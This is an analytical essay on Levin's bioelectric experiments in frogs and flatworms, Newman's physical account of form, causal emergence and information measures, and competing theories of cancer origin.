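Early in the development of the African clawed frog, two small patches of cells at the front of the embryo become about 10 millivolts more negative than their neighbors. In *Transmembrane voltage potential controls embryonic eye patterning in Xenopus laevis*, Pai, Aw and colleagues (2012) found that these patches appear before the eyes begin to form and that their cells become part of the lens and retina. When the researchers made the cells less negative, nearly half the tadpoles had malformed eyes. Doing the same to cells on the embryo's belly side had no significant effect on the eyes.

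To grow eyes elsewhere, they injected four-cell embryos with RNA for a defective potassium channel, which changes the cells' voltage. About 20 percent of the tadpoles had extra eye tissue, often only a patch of lens or pigment, and 7.5 percent had a complete extra eye. Some of this tissue was on the gut or the tail. RNA for proteins that don't affect voltage produced no extra eyes. Adding a channel with the opposite electrical effect cut the share with extra eye tissue from 20 percent to 2 percent.

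Several unrelated channels also produced extra eyes, which suggests that the voltage matters more than the channel. Only a narrow range of voltages seems to work. Using a sodium channel, Pai and colleagues varied the voltage by keeping embryos in four concentrations of sodium, and extra eyes appeared at only one concentration.

The natural voltage patches can be measured before the eyes form, and they predict where the eyes will be. But the voltage only marks the location. It has no feature corresponding to the lens or the layers of the retina, which the cells produce by turning on genes that every cell in the embryo has.

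Pai and colleagues' proposed mechanism also looks like a switch. Changing the voltage turned on *Pax6*, a gene needed for eyes, in parts of the embryo where it is normally off. Interfering with *Pax6* disrupted the natural voltage patches in 19 of 25 embryos. They suggest that voltage and *Pax6* reinforce each other. This positive feedback drives a system further in the direction it has started to go and can then hold it there, unlike a thermostat's negative feedback.

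A tadpole that has grown an eye on its gut keeps it. Levin could say that the intervention changed the target to include a third eye, but if every abnormal result counts as a new target, no result could count against the idea that tissues have targets. To show that the extra eye is a target, an experimenter would have to remove part of it and find that the tissue replaced the missing part and then stopped. Two-headed flatworms pass a similar test, since they regrow both heads after losing them.

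Levin also describes tadpoles that had one eye on the tail and none in the head, yet saw well enough to pass a training test with colored light. Their nervous systems could use an eye in a place where tadpoles never evolved one. This is impressive flexibility in behavior, but the eye stayed on the tail, so the tissue didn't correct its anatomy.

### Frog legs

An adult clawed frog that loses a hind leg usually grows only a spike of cartilage. In 2022 Nirosha Murugan, Levin and others tried to improve on this with a mixture of drugs in a silk gel, which a wearable cap called the BioDome held against the wound for 24 hours. Freethink's *“BioDome” triggers near-complete limb regeneration in frogs* reports that they amputated legs from 115 frogs. Some got the drugs, some got the cap without the drugs, and others got neither. The researchers followed the frogs for 18 months.

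According to the figure caption reproduced in Reptiles Magazine's *African Clawed Frogs Regenerate Hind Limbs With Drug Therapies*, the treated legs were longer than the controls after two and a half months and had toe-like projections by nine months, while both control groups had spikes. Bone volume was also higher in treated legs (p < 0.001). If each frog supplied one value, the reported statistics imply that the comparison of soft tissue length used 22 frogs and the comparison of bone used 18, far fewer than 115. The cap alone helped slightly, so the right comparison for judging the drugs is the group that got the cap without them.

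The frogs could feel touch on the new legs and swim with them, but according to SciTechDaily, the toes had no bone inside. The missing bone doesn't rule out a stored target, since a thermostat can be set correctly even if the heater is too weak to reach that temperature. But a year and a half of growth from one day of treatment doesn't show that there was a target either. Murugan's own explanation, in the Wyss Institute's *Achieving a milestone scientists regrow frogs lost leg*, describes a developmental switch, since it says that frogs "may have dormant regenerative capabilities that can be triggered into action".

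Physics Today's *Bioelectric signaling controls tissue shape and structure* makes the same point about an earlier experiment, in which a change in voltage made tadpoles regrow legs at an age when they normally can't. The voltage change contained no information about muscles or toes, which the cells could already make.

In *Limb-localized induction of regeneration reshapes brain and amputation-site transcriptional states*, Russell, Miller and colleagues (2026) later examined gene activity in frogs from this work. Treated wounds showed signs of cell stress at 11 and 24 hours that were gone a week later. They also showed less activity in genes involved in scarring. Either change could be an early sign that a leg will regrow. But the researchers had to take the frogs' brains for analysis, so they couldn't see whether the frogs with the strongest signs would have grown the best legs. They also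 compared amputation alone with amputation followed by both the drugs and the cap, so they couldn't separate the drugs' effect from the cap's.

### Heads that tolerate barium

The flatworms that lost their heads in barium chloride regrew heads that could tolerate it. The new heads had normal anatomy but altered gene activity. Because barium is new to flatworms, this is the best candidate of the four experiments for a tissue correcting damage by a new route.

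Flatworms normally regrow lost heads, so only the new head's tolerance of barium needs a special explanation. Barium blocks potassium channels, which can leave nerve cells overactive. In many animals, nerve cells that stay overactive for a long time change their own channels until their activity returns to its usual level. If flatworm nerve cells do this too, the experiment does involve a real setpoint, but it is for each cell's activity, not the shape of the head. Alternatively, cells may vary in how well they tolerate barium, and the new head may come from those that survived.

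Counting the genes that change isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, because one adjustment in a cell can alter the activity of hundreds of genes. Sampling many worms throughout the weeks of regrowth would be more informative. If each cell is correcting its own activity, different worms should make similar changes in a similar order. If the worms are searching for a solution, some should try changes that fail, and different worms might end up with different solutions. Experimenters could also try several unnatural disturbances that have little in common with barium. If a worm rebuilt a normal head after each of them, using different genes each time, its recovery would be much harder to explain as a standard response.

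As a control, researchers could also cut the heads off worms in plain water, let the heads regrow, and only then add barium. If the new heads survived, regrowth alone would be enough to produce tolerance.

### Looking for intermediate settings

None of the four experiments shows graded rewriting. Flatworms grow one head or two, apart from a few percent that have no eyes, and a patch of tadpole tissue either becomes part of an eye or doesn't. When Pai and colleagues reduced an electrical disturbance in steps, the share of tadpoles with malformed eyes fell from 48 to 21 percent. This shows that the size of the disturbance affected how often eyes were malformed, but not that it controlled what kind of eye the tadpole built.

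Octanol has a subtler effect on another flatworm, *Girardia dorotocephala*. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* reports that worms treated with it can regrow heads shaped like those of other species, ranging from rounded to almost triangular. This is closer to graded control because several shapes are possible, but worms given the same treatment grow different heads, so the experimenter can't choose the shape. To show graded rewriting, an experimenter would have to set the voltage to an intermediate value, correctly predict a head of intermediate width, and get the same width again when the worm regrows its head after amputation.

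### Newman's materials

The biologist Stuart Newman instead argues, in *Form, function, mind* (2023), that animal forms come largely from the physical properties of tissues. Cells in an embryo stick together but can still move past one another, as molecules do in a liquid. A clump of these cells rounds up into a ball, and two kinds of cell that stick with different strengths separate into layers, like oil and water. If one side of each cell is less sticky, the clump can form a hollow. If the cells become elongated and slide between one another, the clump gets longer. Interacting chemicals can add repeated structures such as fingers.

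These processes can restore a shape without storing it. If you cut a drop of oil in two, each half becomes round, although nothing in the oil represents a sphere. Some of the regularity that Levin attributes to setpoints may arise in the same way.

Newman also argues against the idea that embryos follow a program. Researchers have combined early sheep and goat embryos and produced living animals with a mixture of features, whereas mixing the parts of two computers running different software wouldn't produce a working computer. The result is also a problem for the idea of a detailed stored target, because the sheep cells and the goat cells should have different targets. Levin could reply that the joined cells settle on a compromise, but he would have to explain how.

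Newman thinks attractors can describe a switch between closely related cell states, but not the whole range of cell types in an animal. A network's attractors depend on the mathematics of its connections, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if hundreds of them all turned out to be useful cells that work well together. A choice between head and tail may be simple enough to escape this objection, although it involves whole regions of the body rather than just closely related cell types.

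Newman's account has the most trouble explaining the two-headed flatworms. Three days of treatment can change a worm's form for months, but wouldn't do the same to a drop of oil. Newman accepts that something more is going on, and writes that bioelectricity "stabilizes, records, and (uncannily) resurrects" forms that physical processes first produced. If it records them, then tissue does store something about its anatomy, which is a large part of what Levin claims. Newman's view seems strongest at explaining why tissues can build heads, layers and limbs at all, and weaker at explaining what determines which one a fragment builds.

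In reply, Levin and Resnik accept that material properties help to explain normal development, but say that biologists also need to explain how cells adjust to surprises and still reach the right anatomy. They are right to ask for this, although oil drops show that some adjustment results from the material alone. They also mention cells that improvise new forms when removed from the body. Those cases fit Newman's view at least as well, because a form that no ancestor had is hard to attribute to a stored target.

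They argue more generally against explaining such networks by their electrical connections alone, which they say would be like denying that computer algorithms exist because the laws of electricity explain what each electron does. This is a good reply to someone who insists on describing every ion, but not to someone who proposes an attractor, which is also a property of the whole network. A biologist can use an attractor to predict what a worm will build without following individual ions or mentioning a goal.

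### Repeating the experiments

The original studies of all four effects come from Levin's laboratory and its collaborators, so repeats by unconnected groups would be especially valuable. Russell and colleagues' frog study isn't an independent repeat, because it used samples from the original experiment and involved some of the same researchers.

Other work bears on the flatworm experiment without repeating it. *The Flatworm Macrostomum lignano Is a Powerful Model Organism* recounts that in the 1940s and 1950s Marsh and Beams used electricity to control which end of a flatworm fragment became the head. This supports the claim that electrical conditions affect the choice between head and tail, but not the claim that a brief change rewrites a lasting memory. *Spontaneous ectopic head formation enables reversal of the body axis polarity* (2025) describes a microscopic flatworm that sometimes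 grows a second head without treatment. The researchers cut up six two-headed worms and watched the fragments' descendants divide 69 times, and none of the offspring had two heads. So a second head is not enough by itself to change what later generations build. This doesn't contradict Durant and colleagues, because the species and the cause of the second head were both different.

The frog experiment would be slow to repeat because regrowth takes many months, as Levin notes in *Drug cocktail enables frogs to regenerate amputated limbs* (Lansdowne). The flatworm experiment takes about six weeks for two rounds of regrowth. Another laboratory could improve on it by measuring the voltage of every normal-looking treated worm before the second cut. Of 200 worms, about 50 should grow two heads and the rest one. Someone who hadn't seen the outcomes could then try to predict them from the voltages.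 If the predictions were no more accurate than guesses based on the one-in-four rate, the voltage pattern would not be a plan that specifies how many heads each worm will grow.

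## Causal emergence and other information measures

Experiments on flatworms can only show something about flatworms, so some researchers want a number that anyone could calculate for any system to show whether the whole does something its parts don't. Levin and Resnik argue that biologists shouldn't assume the lowest level of description is the best one, because some systems have higher levels "that do the work that their parts do not do". If a tissue is such a system, a list of what each cell does would leave out part of what causes the tissue's behavior, and the tissue would look more like an agent in its own right.

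They cite work by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who proposed a theory of "causal emergence" with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi in 2013. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) explains the idea with a thermostat that reads 20 degrees. The room's temperature is a better answer to what caused the reading than the exact positions of the air molecules. Countless other arrangements of the molecules would have produced the same reading, but any other temperature would have changed it.

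### Effective information

The theory needs a way to score how well a system's present state determines its next one. Effective information (EI) does this in bits. You put the system into each of its possible states equally often, record which state follows, and calculate

EI = *H*(next state) − average *H*(next state, given the state you chose)

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 0 when the outcome is certain, 1 bit for a fair coin flip and 2 bits for four equally likely options. EI is the average amount by which knowing the present state reduces uncertainty about the next one.

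Suppose a system has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3 it goes at random to one of those three, and from state 4 it never moves. Over all your trials the four next states are equally common, so *H*(next state) is 2 bits. The next state is certain after state 4, but after any other state it has three equally likely values, so the uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The average uncertainty is ¾ × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so EI is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

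We can group states 1, 2 and 3 as "A" and call state 4 "B". A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. The next group is as uncertain as a coin toss until you know the starting group, and then it is certain, so EI is 1 bit. That is 0.19 bits more than for the detailed description. Hoel and his co-authors call such a gain causal emergence.

The same score can be broken down as

EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ *n*

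where *n* is the number of states. Determinism is 1 if every state has only one possible successor and 0 if the next state is completely random. Degeneracy is high when many states lead to the same successor, so that the result reveals little about its cause. The four-state description scores (0.41 − 0) × 2 and the two-state description (1 − 0) × 1. Grouping halves the second factor but more than doubles the first.

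### Where the gain comes from

If you choose every state equally often, the system is in state 4 a quarter of the time, but if you choose each group equally often, it is there half the time. The two scores therefore come from different sets of trials, and the gain disappears if you use the same trials for both descriptions.

| How often you choose state 4 | EI, four states | EI, two groups |
|---|---|---|
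| A quarter of the time | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Critics including the philosophers Joe Dewhurst, Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee have objected that causal emergence may come from this choice of interventions and not from the system. The example follows a general rule. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reconciling emergences* that grouping states can never increase the information between present and future as long as the weights stay the same.

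The objection doesn't depend on randomness either. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (2026) analyzes a deterministic system of two software components in which a fault in either one spreads to both. A description that specifies which components are faulty gives 0.81 bits, while one that specifies only how many are faulty gives 0.92 bits. The first description also gives 0.92 bits when it uses the second's weights.

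One of Hoel's replies, in *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), compares choosing a level of description to choosing a code for a noisy telephone line. Engineers define a line's capacity as the most information it can carry with the best mix of signals, and a good grouping can produce that mix. In the example above, the capacity is 1 bit and the two groups reach it, which is a good reason to use them. But the capacity belongs to the four-state system, so grouping the states doesn't add anything.

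He also argues that forcing both levels to use the same weights would be absurd. Someone testing whether a switch controls a light tries "on" and "off" equally often, without asking how many arrangements of atoms count as each. This seems to justify equal weights for switches. But if the weights differ between levels, the two scores measure different things, and it is unclear why subtracting one from the other should measure causal power.

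Another reply is that EI is only one measure among many. *Consilience in Causation* reports that every measure of causation it examined showed some causal emergence, under several ways of choosing interventions. An earlier version, *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), acknowledges one exception, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had also pointed out. Overall EI doesn't rise if you choose states as often as they naturally occur. But Hoel himself says that these measures all depend on how reliably a cause brings about its effect and how rarely the effect happens without it, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. Grouping states also makes reliability easier to achieve, much as a forecast of rain this week is more likely to be right than a forecast of rain at a particular hour.

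### The 2025 revision

Hoel's newer theory drops the factor log₂ *n* and scores each description by determinism minus degeneracy alone. The four-state description gets 0.41 and the two-group description gets 1. Hoel says a grouped description can still score higher when both levels use naturally occurring weights, which would answer the critics.

The gain remains in the four-state example. If you choose state 4 a quarter of the time in both descriptions, the four-state description scores 0.41 and the grouped description scores 0.81. Both carry 0.81 bits, but the first score is that amount divided by the 2 bits four states could carry, and the second is divided by the 1 bit two groups could carry. The new measure shows that the grouped description uses more of its capacity, not that the groups determine more of the future.

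Hoel describes a case where the old and new theories give different results. Eight states form two blocks of four, and each state moves at random within its own block. EI is 1 bit for both the eight states and the two blocks, so there is no emergence under the 2013 theory. The new measure rises from 0.33 to 1 when the states are grouped into blocks. Hoel takes this as a real case of emergence that the old theory missed. A critic could take it as confirmation that the old gain comes from changing the weights, because that gain vanishes exactly when grouping leaves the weights unchanged, as it does here with blocks of equal size.

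The revision also no longer selects a single level. It moves in steps from the most detailed description to a coarser one and measures how much each step adds. In the four-state example, the detailed description scores 0.41, merging two of the three mixing states adds 0.17, and merging the third adds 0.42. In a tissue, the cells would keep their causal role and the tissue would contribute something further, which is easier to accept than the old theory's suggestion that the higher level replaces the lower one.

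Both theories need uncertainty at the lower level. Hoel accepts that causal emergence vanishes if every lower-level state has exactly one successor and no two states share one. A biologist's model of a cell looks random partly because it leaves out most of the cell's molecules. Adding some of them might shrink the gain, so the score would depend on how much the biologist left out. Hoel replies that only a model of the entire universe could remove all uncertainty, and nobody could intervene in that model from outside. His reply is fair, but it makes causal emergence a fact about a system as modeled at a certain level of detail.

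### Choosing the groups

The review *Emergence* (2025) notes that a researcher using Hoel's theory must either fix the grouping of states beforehand or search for the grouping with the highest effective information (EI). The choice makes a large difference even with four states.

| Grouping | EI |
|---|---|
| Each state separate | 0.81 bits |
| 1 and 2 together, 3 and 4 separate | 0.92 bits |
| 1, 2 and 3 together, 4 separate | 1 bit |
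| 1 and 2 together, 3 and 4 together | 0.08 bits |
| 1 separate, the rest together | 0.01 bits |

The last two groupings fail because they put state 4 with states that behave differently. An experimenter told to put the system in "3 or 4" wouldn't know what to expect, since the system leaves one of those states and stays in the other. Hoel's revision discards groupings that misrepresent the detailed dynamics in this way. According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), other researchers also require the groups to predict the detailed states to a set accuracy.

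These rules help when the system's transition probabilities are known exactly, but biologists have to estimate them. Ten states can be grouped in 115,975 ways, and the best grouping out of that many will often look good by luck. A researcher who finds emergence by searching through groupings therefore needs to run the same search on scrambled data and compare the scores.

### Decomposing information

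Rosas and colleagues ask, without using groupings, whether the whole predicts something about the future that no part predicts alone. They call this synergy. Suppose you toss two coins repeatedly, and a hidden rule makes them match if they matched last time and differ if they differed. Knowing how one coin landed doesn't help you predict how either will land next, but knowing whether the two match now lets you predict with certainty whether they will match next. Rosas and colleagues call this pattern causal decoupling, because a property of the whole predicts its own future without predicting that of any single part. When the whole predicts the future of one part, they call it downward causation.

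This approach can use recordings of what a system does, so researchers don't have to put the system into every possible state. This matters in biology because even 20 cells that can each be on or off have about a million joint states. But "causal" then means only "predictive". A falling barometer, for example, predicts a storm without causing it.

Rosas and colleagues also object to giving every state equal weight, because this includes transitions that the system may never make. They say this can make a large difference in systems with several attractors. The four-state system has two attractors, A and B, and never leaves whichever one it is in. Someone who only watched it would always see the same group and learn nothing from it. The same could be true of flatworm tissue that is either head or tail. Hoel answers that observation gives the wrong result in such cases. A chain of devices that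 each copy their input perfectly has a strong causal structure even if its input never varies, and a measure based on natural variation will miss it.

Synergy also depends on how a system is described. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that a system may have emergence when divided into parts one way but not another. For example, you could describe the two coins by which side coin 1 shows and whether the coins match. Matching is then one of the parts and predicts its own future alone, so the synergy disappears even though the coins behave exactly as before.

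The table below compares the measures, assuming each system starts in a random state. For the synergy score in the first row, the four states are the settings of two switches, and the system gets stuck when both are on.

| System | Gain in EI | Gain on the 2025 measure | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four states, three of them mixing | 0.19 bits | 0.59 | At least 0.19 bits |
| Two coins, described one by one | 0 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
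| The same coins, described by coin 1 and whether they match | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

So the claim that a tissue shows causal emergence is incomplete unless it specifies the measure, the parts and the weights. Some researchers now interpret causal emergence more modestly. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026), which splits EI into the contributions of single parts and of combinations, describes emergence as a compression of causal structure.

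### Simulated gene networks

In *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence*, Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin (2025) applied a synergy-based measure to computer models of 29 gene networks derived from experiments. They conditioned the networks by pairing stimuli, calculated the score before, during and after training, and found that training raised it. The networks responded in five distinct ways, which didn't match the usual classifications of network structure but correlated with biological categories. Pigozzi and colleagues conclude that learning can "reify the existence of an agent emerging over its parts", and suggest that evolution favors this property.

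All of these results are simulations. The equations come from research on real organisms, but nobody trained a living cell.

The score also differs considerably from a comparison of a whole with its genes. In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) apply the same kind of measure to artificial networks. They split the network into two halves, average the activity within each, and measure how well the halves predict each other and themselves a moment later. They assume that the values follow a bell curve, so that correlations contain all the relevant information. They interpret the result as a measure of "selfhood" or integration, not of consciousness.

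Averaging makes the calculation manageable, but it can hide what individual genes do within each half. The bell-curve assumption is a bigger limitation. In the two-coin example, no coin's present side is correlated with any coin's next side, so this method would give a score of zero to a system with a full bit of synergy. A positive score could still be meaningful, but it reflects shared trends more than the kind of synergy that makes emergence interesting.

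The score could also increase after training simply because conditioning can switch a gene on permanently, which moves the network to a different attractor where its genes may rise and fall together more closely. To link the increase to learning, a researcher would compare each trained network with a control given the same stimuli unpaired. Testing the suggestion about evolution requires another null model, random networks with the same number of genes and connections. If conditioning raised their scores just as much, the increase would be a property of networks in general.

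A later simulation makes the link between emergence and memory harder to interpret. *AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models* reports that certain stimuli can erase a network's memory without changing its connections, and that the network keeps the causal emergence it gained from training. If causal emergence stays high after the memory is gone, it isn't measuring what the network remembers, and may instead be measuring how much has happened to the network.

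Learning doesn't always increase integration either. *The Evolution of Neuroplasticity and the Effect on Integrated Information* studied "animats", simple simulated creatures that evolve and also learn during their lives. They integrated less information after learning than at birth. The study used a different measure, so it doesn't contradict the gene-network result, but it counts against a general law that learning makes a system more integrated. By contrast, *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* found that emergence, measured by Rosas's method, and skill at prediction were linked in both directions in simulated networks that forecast their environment.

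### Protein maps and recordings from frog tissue

Hoel's measure has been hard to use on living things because it requires so many interventions. Brennan Klein and colleagues applied it to maps of which proteins bind to each other in more than 1,800 species, covering over eight million interactions. As *Emergence* explains, EI in that study measured the certainty in a network's connections. The maps record possible contacts but not what the proteins did over time, so the result concerns the structure of the maps more than the behavior of a cell.

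Research on frog tissue uses recordings of living cells. Calcium levels inside cells rise and fall as the cells signal, and a fluorescent protein can make these changes visible. In *Information Theory as an Experimental Tool for Integrating Disparate Biophysical Signaling Modules*, McMillen, Walker and Levin (2022) introduced software for analyzing such recordings. They used it to study calcium and actin, a protein in the cell's internal skeleton, in stem cells from frog embryos.

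*Revealing non-trivial information structures in aneural biological tissues via functional connectivity* describes recordings from six organoids made of frog skin, before and after the researchers punctured them. They treated two cells as connected if the calcium level in one gave information about the level in the other. The resulting networks had highly connected hubs and clusters of neighboring cells, and some of this structure remained after the injury. The evidence that the cells were more connected than expected by chance is tentative, described in the paper as "potential evidence for more connectivity than null models".

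Varley, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of brain-like complex information architectures in embryonic tissue of Xenopus laevis*, measured information shared among many cells at once, not only between pairs. They call the patterns they found brain-like, although the tissue has no neurons.

The interpretation depends heavily on the null model. Shuffling each cell's recording in time destroys every relation between cells, so almost any real tissue will look organized by comparison. Calcium can spread from cell to cell in waves, which alone produce clusters and long-range correlations. A stricter test would compare the tissue with a simulated sheet of cells that only pass calcium to their neighbors. If frog tissue showed more synergy than that sheet, passive spreading would not be enough to explain it. If the sheet also looked brain-like, the resemblance would be weak evidence about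 cognition in either tissue or brains.

None of these recordings tests for a setpoint. The puncture comes closest because it is a disturbance, but the structure that remains afterward may have survived the puncture rather than been restored by the tissue.

### From emergence to agency

The four-state system is emergent on all three measures, but it has no goal. If you move it from A to B, it stays in B and does nothing that would count as correcting the change. A gas is also emergent, and nobody thinks it has a goal such as staying at a certain pressure. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey, uses a gas as a typical example of emergence because its molecules collide at random while the gas as a whole follows the laws of thermodynamics.

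Rosas and colleagues report two more cases. The first is the Game of Life, in which squares on a grid turn on and off by a fixed rule, and some patterns travel across the grid and collide. The types of pattern present at the start predicted which types would remain 1,000 steps later, beyond what the individual squares predicted. The score was 0.58, where anything above zero counts as emergence. The second case used signals from 64 electrodes on a monkey's brain to predict the position of its wrist as it reached for things, and the score was again above zero. Since the patterns on the grid, unlike the monkey, had no goal, a positive score can't be used to tell whether a system has one.

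Levin could accept all this and say that emergence is necessary for agency but not sufficient. He and Resnik require an agent to have both a setpoint and well-integrated parts. Measuring causal emergence might show that the parts are integrated, but other experiments would have to show that there is a setpoint.

But effective information (EI) doesn't work well even as a necessary condition. Suppose a room can be cold, comfortable or hot, and a thermostat always makes it comfortable by the next measurement. Since all three states lead to the same one, knowing the present state adds no information about the next, and EI is zero at every level of description. This plasticity is treated as degeneracy in EI, so the better a system corrects toward a fixed setpoint, the lower its score.

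The score rises again if the system includes the dial. Suppose the dial has two positions, and the room always reaches the temperature the dial sets. The dial's position then gives 1 bit about the later temperature, and the starting temperature gives none. This suggests a more useful way to apply the same mathematics. In the flatworm example, if a tissue has a stored target *r*, then *r* should give a lot of information about the final anatomy, and the anatomy *x* just after an injury should give very little. If the tissue has two attractors and no target, the reverse would be true.

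That pattern still wouldn't be enough. If you run a tap into a leaky bucket, the water settles at a level that depends on the tap and not on how full the bucket was, even though nothing measures the level. You can tell because making the hole bigger lowers the water for good, whereas a toilet tank with a float valve lets in more water and refills. So an experimenter would also have to interfere with the process that builds the anatomy, for example by slowing cell division, and see whether the tissue compensates and still reaches the same result.

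Among Durant and colleagues' flatworms that looked normal after octanol, 23 percent grew two heads when cut again in plain water, which untreated worms almost never do. If an experimenter cut equal numbers of both, knowing which worms had been in octanol would give roughly 0.13 bits about how many heads each would grow. A reliable two-position dial would give 1 bit. Knowing which worms already had two heads would give far more information than knowing which had been in octanol, since all two-headed worms regrow two heads. But in those worms the present anatomy and any stored target have changed together, so the information could come from either.

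## Cancer as defection, mutation or tissue breakdown

Levin thinks a cell's cognitive light cone shrinks in cancer because the cell has dropped out of the gap-junction network. It is left with goals on the scale of a single cell, such as feeding and dividing, and the rest of the body becomes part of its surroundings.

Most cancer biologists explain the disease without mentioning goals. They claim that the surrounding tissue helps determine whether a cancer develops, and that cancer cells evolve by natural selection inside the body. These two claims are easy to confuse with Levin's, but both could be true even if no cell has a goal.

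### Four accounts and what they predict

The standard account is somatic mutation theory. A cell acquires a mutation that makes it divide more often or die less readily, so its descendants outnumber their neighbors. One of those descendants acquires another such mutation, and the process repeats until the lineage can invade other tissues. Biologists call mutations that help a lineage grow "drivers". The embryologist Theodor Boveri proposed an early version of the theory in 1914, and Peter Nowell popularized the comparison with Darwinian evolution in 1976.

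Ana Soto and Carlos Sonnenschein, who like Levin work at Tufts, proposed tissue organization field theory. They hold that cells divide and move unless something stops them, so biologists need to explain why cells in healthy tissue mostly stay in place. In their view, cancer begins when a tissue's organization breaks down. They emphasize the interactions between the epithelium, the lining from which most cancers grow, and the stroma, the supporting tissue beneath it.

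In 2015 Athena Aktipis and colleagues described cancer as cheating in a cooperative body. In game theory, cheating, or defection, means benefiting from cooperation without contributing to it. In biology the term refers to effects on reproduction and implies no intention. Healthy cells limit their division, die when they should, share resources, divide up the work and maintain their shared environment. A defecting cell fails to do some of these things. If its lineage multiplies 10 percent faster per generation than a normal lineage of the same size, it will be almost 14,000 times as large after 100 generations. But the body may then die, and the lineage with it, so selection among animals should favor defenses against cancer. Elephants have 20 copies of *TP53*, a gene whose protein stops damaged cells from dividing or kills them, while humans have one. In a 2015 comparison, about 5 percent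 of elephants died of cancer, against 11 to 25 percent of people.

| Account | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Somatic mutation theory | Cells throughout a tumor share driver mutations, and blocking their effects slows it | Tumors that start without driver mutations |
| Tissue organization field theory | Damaging the stroma produces tumors, and healthy tissue makes cancer cells behave normally | Cancer cells that keep growing in healthy tissue |
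| Cancer as defection | Tumor cells out-reproduce their neighbors at the body's expense | Tumor lineages that spread only by chance |
| Levin's disconnection account | Cutting cells off from their neighbors starts cancer, and reconnecting them reverses it | Cutting cells off prevents tumors |

Somatic mutation theory and the defection account fit together easily, since a mutation can turn a cell into a defector.

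### Driver mutations in tumors

Patients with the same type of cancer often have mutations in the same gene. About 90 percent of pancreatic cancers have a mutation in *KRAS*, a gene whose protein promotes cell division, and about half of melanomas have one in *BRAF*, which acts in the same pathway. In *The end of the genetic paradigm of cancer*, Huang, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) call on biologists to drop the theory that mutations cause cancer, and quote Richmond Prehn's suggestion that "cancers beget mutations" more than the reverse. That is probably true of many mutations in a tumor. But if all of them were by-products of cancer, they would be scattered around the genome instead of occurring in the same gene in so many patients.

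Huang and colleagues also argue that mutations can spread through a tumor by chance, and that clear cases of selection are rare. Geneticists can check this by counting silent mutations, which change a gene's DNA but not its protein. Selection has little effect on these, so geneticists can use them to estimate how many protein-changing mutations to expect by chance. If a gene has three times as many protein-changing mutations as expected, about two-thirds of them probably spread because they helped the cell. In 2017 Iñigo Martincorena and colleagues applied this method to 7,664 tumors and estimated that an average tumor has about four protein-changing mutations that selection favored. This is good evidence that cancer cells evolve by selection, although some tumors seem to have few such mutations or none.

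Inherited risk is weaker evidence. A woman who inherits a faulty copy of the DNA repair gene *BRCA1* has about a 70 percent chance of breast cancer by age 80, compared with a lifetime risk of about 13 percent for American women in general. But she has the faulty copy in both her stroma and her epithelium, so the risk alone doesn't show which tissue the problem starts in. The tumor cells have usually lost the working copy too, which supports the mutation theory. *Epistemology of the origin of cancer* (Brücher and Jamall, 2014) puts hereditary cases at under 10 percent of all cancers, including 8 percent of breast cancers and 1 percent of stomach cancers. The low figure doesn't count against the mutation theory, which is mainly about mutations that people acquire during their lives.

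The best drug result comes from chronic myeloid leukemia, in which two chromosomes swap pieces and create an overactive enzyme. Imatinib blocks the enzyme, and in a trial of about 1,100 patients, 83 percent of those who started on it were alive ten years later. When the drug stops working, the cause is often a new mutation that prevents the drug from binding to the enzyme. Huang and colleagues accept this resistance as a case of Darwinian selection.

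Most cancers respond less well to drugs matched to their mutations. According to a 2018 estimate that Huang and colleagues cite, such drugs helped only about 5 percent of American cancer patients. Relapse can also happen without new mutations. Some cells survive treatment by entering a tolerant state, and their descendants may respond to the same drug again after a break. These findings seriously limit the mutation theory as a guide to treatment, but they are weaker evidence about what starts a cancer, because a mutation could start a cancer that continues even after a drug blocks the mutation's effects.

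### Driver mutations in normal skin and esophagus

In 2015 Martincorena and colleagues sequenced 74 cancer genes in 234 tiny samples of normal eyelid skin from four people. Between 18 and 32 percent of the cells had driver mutations, with about 140 such mutations per square centimeter. Three years later they examined the esophagus in nine people aged 20 to 75 who didn't have esophageal cancer. In the middle-aged and older donors, 12 to 80 percent of cells had mutations in the gene *NOTCH1*, and 2 to 37 percent had them in *TP53*.

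Huang and colleagues add that moles often have *BRAF* mutations but rarely become melanomas. Only about 1 percent of cases of Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining that often involves driver mutations, progress to cancer.

Defenders of the mutation theory reply that a cancer usually needs several driver mutations in the same cell. Suppose a tissue has ten billion cells, and each required mutation occurs in a random 1 percent of them.

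| Drivers needed | Cells that have them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million |
| 3 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 1 |

Drivers can therefore be common while cancer remains rare. The calculation is crude, because mutated cells multiply and real mutations aren't spread at random. The reply would also be weak if biologists could choose the number of drivers to fit whatever they found, but the estimate of about four per tumor comes from the tumors themselves, not from how rare cancer is.

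*NOTCH1* fits a simple version of the theory less well, because its mutations are several times more common in normal esophagus than in esophageal cancers. In mice, losing the gene helps cells spread through the normal lining but slows tumor growth. So selection also acts among healthy cells, and it can favor cells that are less dangerous than the ones they replace. A lineage that spreads isn't necessarily defecting, since it might do the body no harm.

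### Tumor cells in healthy surroundings

In the 1970s Beatrice Mintz's group injected cells from a teratocarcinoma, a tumor that contains many kinds of tissue, into early mouse embryos. The embryos grew into mice without cancer, and most of their organs contained descendants of the tumor cells. Huang and colleagues treat this as evidence that healthy surroundings can normalize mutated cells. But they mention that researchers had produced these tumors by implanting normal embryos in a testis, so the cells may not have had any driver mutations.

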